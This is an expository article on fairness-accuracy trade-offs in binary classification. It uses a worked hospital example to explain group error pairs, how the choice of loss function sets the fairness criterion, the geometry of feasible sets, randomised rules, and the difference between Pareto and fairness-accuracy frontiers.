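# Trade-offs between two groups' errors in fair classification: Pareto frontiers and the preferences that select a rule

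## Group errors and the fairness criteria built from them

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes to inform a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, grant bail or offer a treatment. Every practical classifier makes mistakes, rarely at the same rate in every part of the population. Research on fair classification is about how to choose a rule when the people it affects fall into groups, such as by race, sex or income, and a rule that serves one group well may serve another badly.

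With two groups, each classifier can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the groups' average errors. The data determine which points a designer can reach. The Pareto frontier consists of the reachable points where no other available classifier has a lower error for one group without a higher error for the other. Which of these points a designer should pick depends on how much each group's errors matter and on whether a gap between the groups' errors is bad in itself.

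*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) formulated the problem in terms of two groups' errors. The four economists revised the working paper in May 2024 and published it in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026 (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Computer scientists and statisticians already measured unfairness by comparing groups' error rates, and economists had long modelled people who dislike unequal payoffs for their own sake. Liang and colleagues replaced the individual payoffs in those models with group errors. They then studied how a classifier's inputs affect the trade-off in general, whereas earlier work had mostly computed it for one dataset or one measure of error.

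### The model

Health systems in the United States run programmes of extra care for patients with complex needs. Places are limited, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, so a hospital needs some way to find the patients who would benefit most, and many use a commercial algorithm. The model describes such a choice with five ingredients:

- X, the inputs: whatever the classifier can see about a patient, such as past diagnoses, test results and earlier bills.
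- Y, the true type: whether the patient really needs the extra care. Nobody knows this at the time of the decision.
- G, the group, Red or Blue. X may or may not include it.
- The decision d, which is 1 if the hospital enrols the patient and 0 if it does not.
- The loss ℓ(d, y), a number for how bad decision d is for a patient of type y.

A classifier a turns inputs into decisions, and it may toss a coin for some patients. The error of group g is the average loss of its members:

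e_g(a) = E[ℓ(D, Y) | G = g]

Each classifier therefore yields a pair (e_r, e_b), with Red's error first. Liang and colleagues call one classifier more accurate than another if both errors are lower, and fairer if the absolute gap |e_r − e_b| is smaller. They allow any joint distribution of X, Y and G, so the inputs may reveal the group, be systematically higher for one group, or predict need better for one group than for the other.

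Liang and colleagues used the records of 48,784 patients at a large academic hospital that automatically enrolled the 3% with the highest risk scores. They counted patients with more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year as in need, and set the loss at 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A classifier trained to be as accurate as possible for Black patients misclassified about 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of White patients. A rule that enrolled nobody would have misclassified 6% and 2%, respectively. Because so few patients count as in need, a rule can have a low error under this loss without helping anyone, which suggests that the choice of loss matters a great deal.

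The model takes Y as given, so the meaning of a group error also depends on what Y measures. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm behind these data predicted patients' future costs. Less money goes to Black patients because they have worse access to care, so at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that measured errors against cost could have missed this disparity.

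### What the loss function decides

Requiring equal group errors gives different fairness criteria depending on the loss function. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients in each group, of whom 40 in Red and 20 in Blue need extra care, and its classifier sorts them as follows.

| | Red | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs care, enrolled | 30 | 10 |
| Needs care, not enrolled | 10 | 10 |
| Does not need care, enrolled | 10 | 10 |
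| Does not need care, not enrolled | 50 | 70 |

The same 200 decisions give quite different error pairs under different losses.

| Loss | Red's error | Blue's error | What a zero gap means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for any wrong decision | 0.20 | 0.20 | Equal misclassification rates |
| 1 for any enrolment | 0.40 | 0.20 | Equal selection rates (statistical parity) |
| 1 for enrolling a patient without need | 0.10 | 0.10 | Equal shares of the whole group wrongly enrolled |
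| The same, divided by the share of the group without need | 0.167 | 0.125 | Equal false-positive rates |
| 1 for missing a patient in need, divided by the share of the group in need | 0.25 | 0.50 | Equal false-negative rates |

This classifier is perfectly fair by the first standard but unfair to Blue by the last, because Blue members who need care go without it twice as often as Red members who need it.

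Expressing the false-positive rate as a group error requires a loss that depends on the group. The rate is the chance that a patient who does not need care gets a place, so its denominator is the number of patients without need, which is 60 in Red and 80 in Blue. A group error averages over all 100 members of the group. To convert it to the false-positive rate, the loss must weight each false positive by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, in Red and by 1/0.8, or 1.25, in Blue. The same weight works for both groups only if they have the same share of members in need. Without these weights, equalising the group errors equalises the proportion of each whole group that the hospital enrols by mistake, and the classifier shows no gap on that measure. Liang and colleagues state their main results for a loss that ignores the group and note that the results extend to one that depends on it.

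Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that statistical parity permits a decision-maker to choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each group. Statistical parity also rules out the perfect classifier whenever the rate of need differs between groups. In the example, a hospital that made no mistakes would enrol 40% of Red and 20% of Blue.

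In the model, the gap between the two groups' errors measures unfairness, and the size of the errors measures inaccuracy. Misclassification loss works for both purposes, but the loss for statistical parity works only for measuring unfairness. A hospital that tried to minimize it for both groups would enrol nobody and reach an apparently ideal (0, 0). The false-positive loss has the same defect, and under the false-negative loss the ideal is to enrol everybody. A designer who wants accurate decisions and equal selection rates therefore needs separate losses for accuracy and fairness. Liang and colleagues allow for this in an online appendix, where the trade-off has a more complicated shape and only some of the main results hold, in adapted form.

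Equalised odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, fits the template least well. It requires the decision to be independent of the group once the true type is fixed. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the groups must have equal false-positive rates and equal true-positive rates (the chance that a patient in need gets a place). Ferrara (2026) gives the same two-part definition in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. In their working paper, Liang and colleagues instead take the difference between the groups for each type, average the differences over types, and require the average to be zero.

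This is weaker, since a difference in one direction can cancel a difference in the other. In another example with the same 200 patients, 70% of whom do not need care, the hospital enrols 20 of the 40 Red patients in need and 17 of the 20 Blue ones. Among patients without need, it enrols 15 of 60 in Red and 8 of 80 in Blue. Red's true-positive rate is 35 points lower than Blue's (50% against 85%), and its false-positive rate is 15 points higher (25% against 10%). The average of these differences, weighted by the shares of patients without and with need, is 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0. Under the working paper's proposed loss, both groups have an error of 0.325, so the gap is zero, although the classifier treats Red worse if a place should go to those who need it.

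No other choice of loss would fix this, because a gap between two averages gives only one equation and equalised odds consists of two. The two-error model can express either equation alone exactly. Hardt and colleagues call one of them equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates, and therefore equal false-negative rates, when the positive type is the one that deserves the benefit.

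### The conflict with calibration

Error rates measure how often people with a given true label are misclassified, whereas calibration concerns how often people with a given score turn out to be positive. A risk score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other score.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated within both groups cannot also have both the same average across groups for people who are actually positive and the same average across groups for people who are actually negative. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a matching result for yes-or-no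 classifications. Since base rates often differ and perfect prediction is rare, a designer usually has to give up some criterion that a reasonable person could demand. The debate then shifts from whether a classifier is fair to which shortfall is more acceptable.

Chouldechova's proof is one line of arithmetic. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of selected people who are truly positive, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. Within any group,

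FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates p, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, if both groups have a PPV of 0.75 and an FNR of 0.25, and the base rate is 40% for Red and 20% for Blue, the false-positive rates are 16.7% for Red and 6.25% for Blue.

The result explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. In the Florida data that both sides used, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found that Northpointe's claim held at the cut-offs under discussion, and that with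 those base rates, equal reliability made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the same clash to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove more broadly that if the groups' data differ at all, a classifier can pass any finite list of tests that compare group averages and still fail another. This theorem has less moral force than it may seem to, because the failed test is a mathematical construction and need not correspond to anything a person would complain about. The older conflicts involve criteria that people do care about, for reasons that vary by setting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the choice of criterion to the decision being made. False negatives may matter most in a screening test that leads only to a second look. False positives matter most in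 detention, where each one means holding someone who would not have offended, and calibration matters most when a physician reads the score and applies one threshold to everyone.

The two-error model covers only one side of this dispute. The false-positive rate divides by the number of people without need, which is the same for every classifier, so a suitable weight in the loss can reproduce it. PPV divides by the number of people selected, which changes with the classifier, so no loss fixed in advance can reproduce it. A designer who works with group errors has therefore already chosen to measure fairness by what happens to people of a given type, and that choice is itself open to objections.

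### Preferences and utility functions

Choosing among shortfalls requires a ranking. Economists and philosophers use "preference" to mean an agent's comparison of options by whether one is at least as good as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) discusses two properties that most formal work assumes. A preference is complete if it compares every pair of options, and transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. In fair classification, the options are error pairs and the agent is whoever designs or regulates the classifier.

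A utility function assigns each option a number so that the better of two options always has the higher number. For example, a designer who wants the sum of the two groups' errors, e_r and e_b, to be small has the utility −e_r − e_b. The error pair (0.23, 0.28) then has utility −0.51 and (0.31, 0.31) has −0.62, so the first is better. If another designer also subtracts three times the gap between the errors, the utilities become −0.66 and −0.62, and the second pair is better even though both groups have higher errors. Only the order of the utilities matters, so doubling them all or adding ten to each describes the same preference.

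A utility represents a preference if it ranks all pairs of group errors exactly as the preference does. It is much easier to find a utility that only rationalises one choice, meaning that the chosen pair maximises it among the available pairs. Many utilities can have the same best pair but rank the others differently, so we can infer little about the full ranking from a single choice.

Any complete and transitive preference over a finite set of options has a utility function, a theorem stated in the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. When classifiers may randomise, error pairs form a continuum, and a preference over them may not have one. The standard counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits to the economist Gérard Debreu, is a lexicographic preference, in which one consideration has absolute priority and a second only breaks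 ties.

A designer can rank any two error pairs without contradiction and still have a preference that no utility function represents. One example is a designer who always prefers the smaller gap, regardless of total error, and compares total error only when two gaps are equal. Pairs with the same gap still differ in total error, so a utility function would have to give each gap its own interval of values, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a rational number that no other interval contains. This is impossible because the rational numbers are countable, while the possible gaps fill a whole interval and are not.

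## The set of error pairs a classifier can reach

A designer can choose only among the error pairs that some classifier can produce from the available inputs, although a preference can rank any pair, including (0, 0). The shape of this feasible set determines how much one group's error must rise to lower the other's. A designer can draw the set from a few numbers about each input value.

### A sum of line segments

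Suppose the inputs X take finitely many values, called cells. Everyone in a cell has the same inputs, so a classifier is defined by giving, for each cell x, the probability a(x) that a person in that cell receives decision 1. In a deterministic classifier, every a(x) is 0 or 1.

Moving a whole cell from decision 0 to decision 1 changes group g's error by

Δ_g(x) = s_g(x) × m_g(x),

where s_g(x) is the share of the group in that cell and m_g(x) is how much higher the average loss of those members is under decision 1 than under decision 0. If e_g(0) is the group's error when everyone receives decision 0, then

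e_g(a) = e_g(0) + Σ_x a(x) Δ_g(x).

The formula only multiplies the decision probabilities by constants and adds the results, so the errors are linear in those probabilities. Liang and colleagues use this to prove that the feasible set is a closed convex polygon. With n cells, the possible lists of probabilities fill an n-dimensional cube, whose 2ⁿ corners are the deterministic rules. The formula maps this cube linearly into the plane. A linear map keeps straight lines straight, so the image is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The image is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, so each group has a lowest error that some classifier attains. Each corner of the polygon is the image of a corner of the cube, so some deterministic rule produces it.

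In the formula, each cell contributes a line segment from (0, 0) to (Δ_r(x), Δ_b(x)), and a(x) sets how far along it to go. The feasible set is the polygon of all points reached by starting at (e_r(0), e_b(0)) and adding one point from each segment. Each segment supplies at most two sides of the polygon, one opposite the other, so with 20 cells the polygon has at most 40 corners, even though there are more than a million deterministic rules.

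### Three cells, eight rules

Suppose a hospital knows one fact about each patient, and this fact sorts patients into three cells. A positive patient is one who needs extra care, decision 1 is to enrol the patient, and any wrong decision has a loss of 1.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Red in the cell | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Positive rate, Red | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
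| Share of Blue in the cell | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Positive rate, Blue | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Change in Red's error from enrolling the cell | −0.10 | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| Change in Blue's error from enrolling the cell | +0.20 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

In cell 1, three-quarters of the Red patients need care. Leaving the cell out misclassifies them and adds 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to Red's error. Enrolling it misclassifies the remaining quarter and adds 0.05, so enrolment lowers Red's error by 0.10. Only a quarter of the Blue patients in cell 1 need care, so enrolment raises Blue's error by 0.20. But both groups have lower error if the hospital enrols cell 2 and leaves out cell 3.

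| Cells enrolled | Red's error | Blue's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The eight rules produce only six different error pairs, because cells 2 and 3 have opposite effects, so enrolling both gives the same errors as enrolling neither. Their segments are parallel, which makes the polygon a parallelogram instead of a hexagon. Its corners are (0.13, 0.48), (0.23, 0.28), (0.87, 0.52) and (0.77, 0.72), and the other two pairs are the midpoints of its long sides.

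The parallelogram is symmetric about (0.5, 0.5) because reversing every decision changes each group's error rate from e to 1 − e. Half of the feasible set is therefore of little practical interest. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses the same reflection for the two error rates within a single group.

The Red-best point, where Red's error is lowest, is (0.13, 0.48), which the hospital reaches by enrolling cells 1 and 2. The Blue-best point is (0.23, 0.28), which it reaches by enrolling only cell 2. The smallest-gap point is (0.31, 0.31), the lowest point of the parallelogram where the two errors are equal. No deterministic rule produces it, but the hospital can reach it by enrolling everyone in cell 2, nobody in cell 1, and each patient in cell 3 with probability 1/4.

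It can also reach (0.31, 0.31) by leaving out cells 1 and 3 and enrolling patients in cell 2 with probability 3/4. This policy turns away a quarter of the people in a cell where most need a place, while the other gives extra places to people who mostly do not need them. Misclassification loss counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a designer who looks only at error pairs would be indifferent between the two policies.

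### The order in which cells switch

With three cells, a designer can list every rule, but with more cells it helps to have a direct way to trace the lower boundary, which gives the lowest possible error for Blue at each level of Red's error. Proposition 2 of Liang and colleagues' working paper supplies one for the case where every rule is available. For each cell, take the ratio of Blue's error change to Red's,

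h(x) = Δ_b(x) / Δ_r(x).

We start from the rule that is best for Red, then reverse the decision in one cell at a time, in increasing order of ratio.

Every reversal raises Red's error, and h(x) is the change in Blue's error for each unit of that rise. This holds whether the reversal enrols a cell or removes it, since going the other way flips the signs of both changes and leaves the ratio alone. A ratio of −2 means that Blue's error falls by 0.02 for every 0.01 that Red's rises. Sorting by the ratio therefore makes the trades that are best for Blue first. It also gives the segments in order of slope, and the slopes along the bottom of a convex polygon always increase from left to right. (If a cell makes no difference to Red, its segment is vertical and the ratio is undefined. The starting rule should simply give that cell the decision that is better for Blue.)

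In the example, cell 1 has a ratio of −2, and cells 2 and 3 both have a ratio of 0.375. Reversing cell 1 moves the errors from (0.13, 0.48) to (0.23, 0.28). Cells 2 and 3 can then be reversed in either order because their ratios are equal, and this moves the errors through (0.55, 0.40) to (0.87, 0.52). The path crosses the diagonal at (0.31, 0.31), a quarter of the way from (0.23, 0.28) to (0.55, 0.40). If the hospital had reversed cell 2 first, the errors would have moved from (0.13, 0.48) to (0.45, 0.60), which lies on the upper boundary.

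The groups' interests conflict in cells with a negative ratio and agree in cells with a positive one. The path therefore reaches the Blue-best point where the ratios change from negative to positive, and every later reversal hurts both groups. A reversal with a ratio between 0 and 1 hurts Red more than Blue, so it narrows the gap as long as Red has the lower error. Only a designer who cares about the gap would consider such a reversal. A point between two corners corresponds to a partly completed reversal, so it needs a coin toss in only one cell.

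The working paper's text reverses a sign when it defines the starting rule. It makes decision 1 best for a group when Δ_g(x) is zero or positive, but a positive value means that decision 1 raises the group's error, so decision 1 is best when Δ_g(x) is negative. As printed, the rule would enrol only cell 3 in the example and start from (0.87, 0.52), the worst point for Red. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, which defines Red's best decision as the left-hand end of each cell's segment.

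### What randomising means for a patient

The convexity of the feasible set depends on randomisation. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* proves convexity for error rates by using one classifier with probability λ and another otherwise, so that each error rate is the weighted average of the two classifiers' rates. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) likewise defines a randomised classifier as one that draws a classifier at random and then uses it to make the prediction. It points out that randomising allows better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

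Two patients with identical records can therefore receive different decisions, and nothing about either of them explains why. One in four patients in cell 3 gets a place. A hospital might defend this as a lottery for scarce places, but that defense would be harder to make to a patient in cell 2 whom the other policy turns away to equalize the groups' errors.

How often the hospital tosses the coin also matters. Suppose it makes one draw for the whole year, enrolling cell 2 alone with probability 3/4 and cells 2 and 3 with probability 1/4. The expected errors are (0.31, 0.31), but the actual errors in any year are either (0.23, 0.28), a gap of 5 points against Blue, or (0.55, 0.40), a gap of 15 points against Red. If the hospital instead makes a separate draw for each patient, the actual errors in a large population will be close to (0.31, 0.31). The two procedures are equivalent in the model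 because it includes only expected errors, but a regulator who audited the hospital once a year would see a clear difference.

If the law forbade randomising, the hospital in the example would have six error pairs to choose from. The smallest gap would be 0.05 instead of zero, and the hospital could not choose compromises such as (0.18, 0.38), halfway between the Red-best and Blue-best points. The loss is this large because the cells are large. Cell 3 holds 40% of Red, and a deterministic rule must treat everyone in it alike.

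Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study finer inputs, which vary smoothly enough that few people lie close to any cut-off between the two decisions. They work in three dimensions, with two accuracy errors and a gap that may use a different loss function. Under their condition, the feasible set is strictly convex, so its boundary has no flat parts. A classifier reaches the boundary only if it is a threshold rule, which gives decision 1 exactly when a fixed weighted sum of the decision's effects on the three quantities falls on one side of zero. This resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the most powerful test of one hypothesis against another applies a cut-off to a likelihood ratio. Any classifier that randomises for more than a negligible part of the population ends up strictly inside the set,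 so a ban on randomising would leave every point on the boundary within reach.

Real records usually mix smooth measurements, such as blood pressure, with categories, such as past diagnoses. For statistical purposes, Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, suggest adding smoothly distributed noise to each discrete input, with the noise small enough to change the feasible set as little as one likes. The classifier can then be deterministic, but the noise randomises decisions in place of a coin flip, since two identical patients receive different noisy records. A law against randomised decisions would therefore achieve little unless it also covered noise in the inputs.

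*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves that for linear regression with squared loss, the feasible error pairs form a closed convex set without randomising, provided that there are at least two coefficients to choose and neither group's inputs are redundant. Because a regression predicts a number, a designer can compromise between the groups by adjusting the prediction. Randomising provides the intermediate value that a yes-or-no decision otherwise lacks.

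### Limits on the available rules

Designers often cannot use every rule. Liang and colleagues therefore start from any set of permitted classifiers, such as linear ones, and let the designer randomise among them. The feasible set is still convex, but it need not be a sum of segments, and the ordering by ratios can fail. Suppose the hospital must enrol cell 1 whenever it enrols cell 2, perhaps because patients in cell 1 have waited longer. This eliminates two of the eight rules, including the best one for Blue. Blue's lowest possible error rises from 0.28 to 0.40, and the feasible set shrinks from a parallelogram to a trapezium with corners (0.13, 0.48), (0.55, 0.40), (0.87, 0.52) and (0.77, 0.72).

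Liang and colleagues observe that the set also stays convex when the number of places is limited. Such a limit can considerably change the conflict between the groups. If Red and Blue are equally large, the three cells hold 30%, 35% and 35% of all patients, and the Red-best rule needs places for 65% of patients. With places for at most 35%, enrolling cell 2 is best for both groups. Both then have their lowest error at the same point, (0.23, 0.28), because no places remain for the patients over whom their interests conflict.

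### Three special cases

**Group identity may be used.** If the hospital can apply a different rule to each group, each combination of cell and group becomes its own cell and affects only one group's error. All segments are then horizontal or vertical, so their sum is a rectangle. In the example, Red's error can take any value from 0.13 to 0.87 and Blue's any value from 0.28 to 0.72, independently. The best corner is (0.13, 0.28), which the hospital reaches by enrolling Red patients in cells 1 and 2 and Blue patients in cell 2.

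The parallelogram fits inside this rectangle and touches each side at one corner. Access to group identity therefore does not lower either group's minimum error, but it lets both groups reach their minimum at once. The smallest-gap point becomes (0.28, 0.28). To get there from the best corner, the hospital has to raise Red's error without lowering Blue's, for instance by randomly reversing the decision for about 20% of Red patients. Liang and colleagues note that the law forbids group-specific rules in some settings, such as lending in the United States.

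When **group is independent of inputs and type**, the two groups have the same shares and the same positive rates in every cell. Each decision changes both errors by the same amount, so the feasible set is a segment of the diagonal. If Blue had Red's numbers in the example, the segment would run from (0.13, 0.13) to (0.87, 0.87), and everyone who prefers lower errors would choose (0.13, 0.13). Liang and colleagues found something close to this in 101,766 hospital records of diabetes patients, where women and men both had errors of about 0.39, whichever group the classifier was trained to serve.

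**Group adds nothing to the inputs.** In this case, the positive rate in each cell is the same for both groups, though the shares may differ. The better decision in each cell is then the same for both groups, so the Red-best and Blue-best points coincide. Suppose Blue keeps its shares in the example but has Red's positive rates. The shared best point is (0.13, 0.16), with cells 1 and 2 enrolled. Blue still has the higher error because 40% of its members are in cell 1, where need is hardest to predict, compared with 20% of Red's. All the ratios h(x) are positive, and the hospital can close the gap only by making both groups worse off, at (0.25, 0.25). In the patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, the best points for Black and White patients were so close that the set looks much like this one.

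### More than two groups

The same construction works for any number of groups. *Optimal Allocation and Volume Under Surface* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the feasible set for G groups, two decisions and any bounded loss, whether or not the inputs take finitely many values. For an input value x, let v(x) be a vector with one entry per group. Each entry is the change in that group's expected loss at x when the decision changes, multiplied by how common x is in that group relative to the whole population. Each point in the feasible set comes from choosing a point on the segment from 0 to v(x) for every x, averaging the chosen points over the population, and adding a fixed starting point. The feasible set contains every point that can be obtained this way. With finitely many cells, it is again a sum of segments, called a zonotope. With continuous inputs, it is a zonoid, a shape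 that zonotopes can approximate arbitrarily closely.

Adding a third group to the three-cell example would usually turn the parallelogram into a solid with six faces and eight corners, one for each deterministic rule. Enrolling cells 2 and 3 gives Red and Blue the same errors as enrolling nobody, but a third group could well have different errors under those two rules.

Feng and colleagues also derive the volume of the set. Draw G people independently from the population, make their lists v(X₁), …, v(X_G) the columns of a square matrix, and take the absolute value of its determinant. The volume is the average of this number over all such draws, divided by G!. For two groups and finitely many cells, the formula reduces to a sum of

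|Δ_r(x) Δ_b(x′) − Δ_b(x) Δ_r(x′)|

over all pairs of cells. In the example, cells 1 and 2 contribute 0.076, cells 1 and 3 contribute another 0.076, and cells 2 and 3 contribute nothing because their segments are parallel. The total of 0.152 is the area of the parallelogram. The rectangle has an area of 0.326, so access to group identity more than doubles the range of possible outcomes.

The volume of the feasible set measures how far a designer can move the groups' errors independently of one another. Feng and colleagues propose it as a measure of how informative the inputs are, but it captures only one aspect of informativeness. When group is independent of inputs and type, the feasible set is a segment with no area, even if the inputs predict need perfectly.

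The definition of fairness is harder to extend beyond two groups than the definition of feasibility, because three groups have three gaps in error between them, and a change in the classifier can narrow one gap while widening another. Liang and colleagues suggest comparing each group's error with the average across groups, and counting a change as fairer only if no group's error moves further from that average.

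## Pareto dominance and fairness-accuracy dominance

Most pairs of group errors in the feasible set are poor choices whatever the designer's priorities, because the designer could reach another pair that is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The pairs that remain depend on whether the criteria include the gap between the two groups' errors.

### Two ways to compare pairs

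Liang and colleagues define two orders:

- One pair **Pareto-dominates** another if neither group's error is higher and at least one is lower.
- One pair **fairness-accuracy-dominates** another if neither group's error is higher, the gap |e_r − e_b| is no wider, and at least one of these three numbers is lower.

The Pareto frontier contains the feasible pairs that no other feasible pair Pareto-dominates. The fairness-accuracy frontier contains the feasible pairs that no other feasible pair dominates in the fairness-accuracy order. The three-cell example shows where the two orders differ.

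| Pair A | Pair B | Gap in A | Gap in B | A Pareto-dominates B? | A fairness-accuracy-dominates B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.23, 0.28) | (0.55, 0.40) | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| (0.23, 0.28) | (0.31, 0.31) | 0.05 | 0 | Yes | No |
| (0.13, 0.48) | (0.45, 0.60) | 0.35 | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| (0.13, 0.48) | (0.23, 0.28) | 0.35 | 0.05 | No | No |

Fairness-accuracy dominance implies Pareto dominance. Two pairs with the same errors also have the same gap, so a strict improvement must include a smaller error for at least one group. The converse is false, as the middle rows show. Adding the gap as a third criterion therefore makes fewer pairs comparable. A pair that nothing Pareto-dominates is not fairness-accuracy-dominated either, so the new frontier keeps every pair on the Pareto frontier and may add others.

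In the third row, the Red-best point does not fairness-accuracy dominate (0.45, 0.60), because (0.45, 0.60) has a smaller gap between the groups' errors. But (0.23, 0.28) has lower errors for both groups and an even smaller gap, so (0.45, 0.60) is on neither frontier.

The extra condition limits how the gains can be split between the groups. Suppose Blue has the higher error, and a new classifier lowers Red's error by x and Blue's by y. The gap shrinks by y − x, so the change counts as an improvement only if Blue, the worse-off group, gains at least as much as Red. Blue's extra gain must also be at most twice the old gap, or Red ends up with the higher error and the gap is wider than before. Moving from (0.45, 0.60) to (0.13, 0.48) fails because it lowers Red's error by 0.32 and Blue's by only 0.12.

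Liang and colleagues decline to rank a change that helps both groups but widens the gap between their errors, because they want an order that very different designers could accept, including those who care only about the gap. They cite experiments on how people divide money. In one, 31% of subjects chose an allocation that was more equal but worse for everyone. They take no position on whether designers should think this way.

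### Skew and balance

Whether the two frontiers coincide depends on how the groups' errors compare at each group's best point. Inputs are skewed towards Red if Red has the lower error at the Red-best point and an error no higher than Blue's at the Blue-best point. Skew towards Blue is defined the same way with the groups swapped, and all other inputs are balanced. In Liu and Molinari's geometric description, if inputs are balanced, the line of equal errors either strictly separates the two best points or passes through both, in which case the two points are the same.

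A designer usually needs to check only one point to tell whether inputs are skewed towards a group. If Red has the lower error under the rule that is best for Blue, it also has the lower error under its own best rule, because switching to that rule cannot raise Red's error or lower Blue's. The inputs are then skewed towards Red.

The three-cell example has this property, because Blue's error is higher than Red's even at the Blue-best point, (0.23, 0.28). So do the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, where White patients have the lower error even under the classifier trained for Black patients. The classifier trained for White patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients.

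### The shape of the frontier

By Theorem 1 of Liang and colleagues' working paper, the fairness-accuracy frontier is the Pareto frontier if the inputs are balanced. If the inputs are skewed towards one group, the fairness-accuracy frontier is the lower boundary of the feasible set from that group's best point to the smallest-gap point. This stretch contains the whole Pareto frontier and continues past the disadvantaged group's best point.

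The proof removes dominated pairs until only the frontier is left. For inputs that are balanced or skewed towards Red, it goes as follows.

1. If the designer can lower both errors by the same amount, the gap stays the same and the new pair dominates the old one. This eliminates the interior of the feasible set and leaves only its lower-left boundary.
2. On any part of that boundary above the Red-best point, Blue has the higher error, and the designer can lower it without changing Red's. The gap narrows, so these pairs go too.
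3. Under balance, Red has the higher error on the part of the boundary beyond the Blue-best point. The designer can lower Red's error alone, which again narrows the gap. Only the stretch between the two best points remains, and this is the Pareto frontier.
4. Under skew towards Red, step 3 fails. Red still has the lower error just beyond the Blue-best point, so lowering it alone would widen the gap.
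5. Between the Blue-best and smallest-gap points, the boundary rises with a slope below 1, because the gap narrows only while Red's error grows faster than Blue's. A pair that dominated a point here would have to lower Blue's error by at least as much as Red's. Such a pair lies down a line with a slope of 1 or more, which passes beneath the boundary, where no pair is feasible. The whole stretch therefore belongs to the frontier.
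6. Beyond the smallest-gap point, Red has the higher error, and lowering it alone narrows the gap. The frontier ends there. (If no feasible pair has equal errors, step 1 has already removed everything beyond this point.)

In the three-cell example, the frontier runs from (0.13, 0.48) to (0.23, 0.28) and then to (0.31, 0.31). Along the first segment, the hospital can lower Blue's error rate only by raising Red's. Moving along the second segment, from the Blue-best point to the smallest-gap point, raises both groups' error rates. With 1,000 patients in each group, this move adds 80 wrong decisions in Red and 30 in Blue.

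If the boundary has slope s, closing the gap between the two groups' errors by one point raises Red's error by 1/(1 − s) points and Blue's by s/(1 − s). Here s is 0.375, so closing the gap by one point raises Red's error by 1.6 points and Blue's by 0.6. At a slope of 0.9, the increases would be 10 and 9 points. Because the boundary is convex, the increases per point never shrink as the hospital moves along it toward equal errors.

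If the hospital may use group identity, this stretch is flat, and the frontier runs from (0.13, 0.28) to (0.28, 0.28).

Rules on the rising stretch look odd when applied to individual patients. An example is enrolling patients from cell 3, where few need care. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a related pattern in frontiers between the decision-maker's utility and a fairness score. For some scores, the frontier includes rules with an upper cut-off, which select people with a lower probability of success over those with a higher one.

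Computer scientists often use "Pareto front" for a different set. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), for example, defines it by comparing classifiers on disparity and overall accuracy, which combines the two groups' errors into one number. The groups' relative sizes therefore affect which compromises a designer sees. If Red and Blue are equally large, the Red-best point has an overall error of 0.305 and a gap of 0.35, and the Blue-best point is better on both, at 0.255 and 0.05. The front then contains only the stretch from the Blue-best point to the smallest-gap point. If Red made up more than two-thirds of the population, the Red-best point would have the lowest overall error, and the front would cover the whole fairness-accuracy frontier.

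### When raising both errors can be consistent with fairness

Corollary 1 applies when the smallest-gap point differs from both groups' best points. In that case, the inputs are skewed if and only if the fairness-accuracy frontier contains two error pairs such that one Pareto-dominates the other but has the wider gap.

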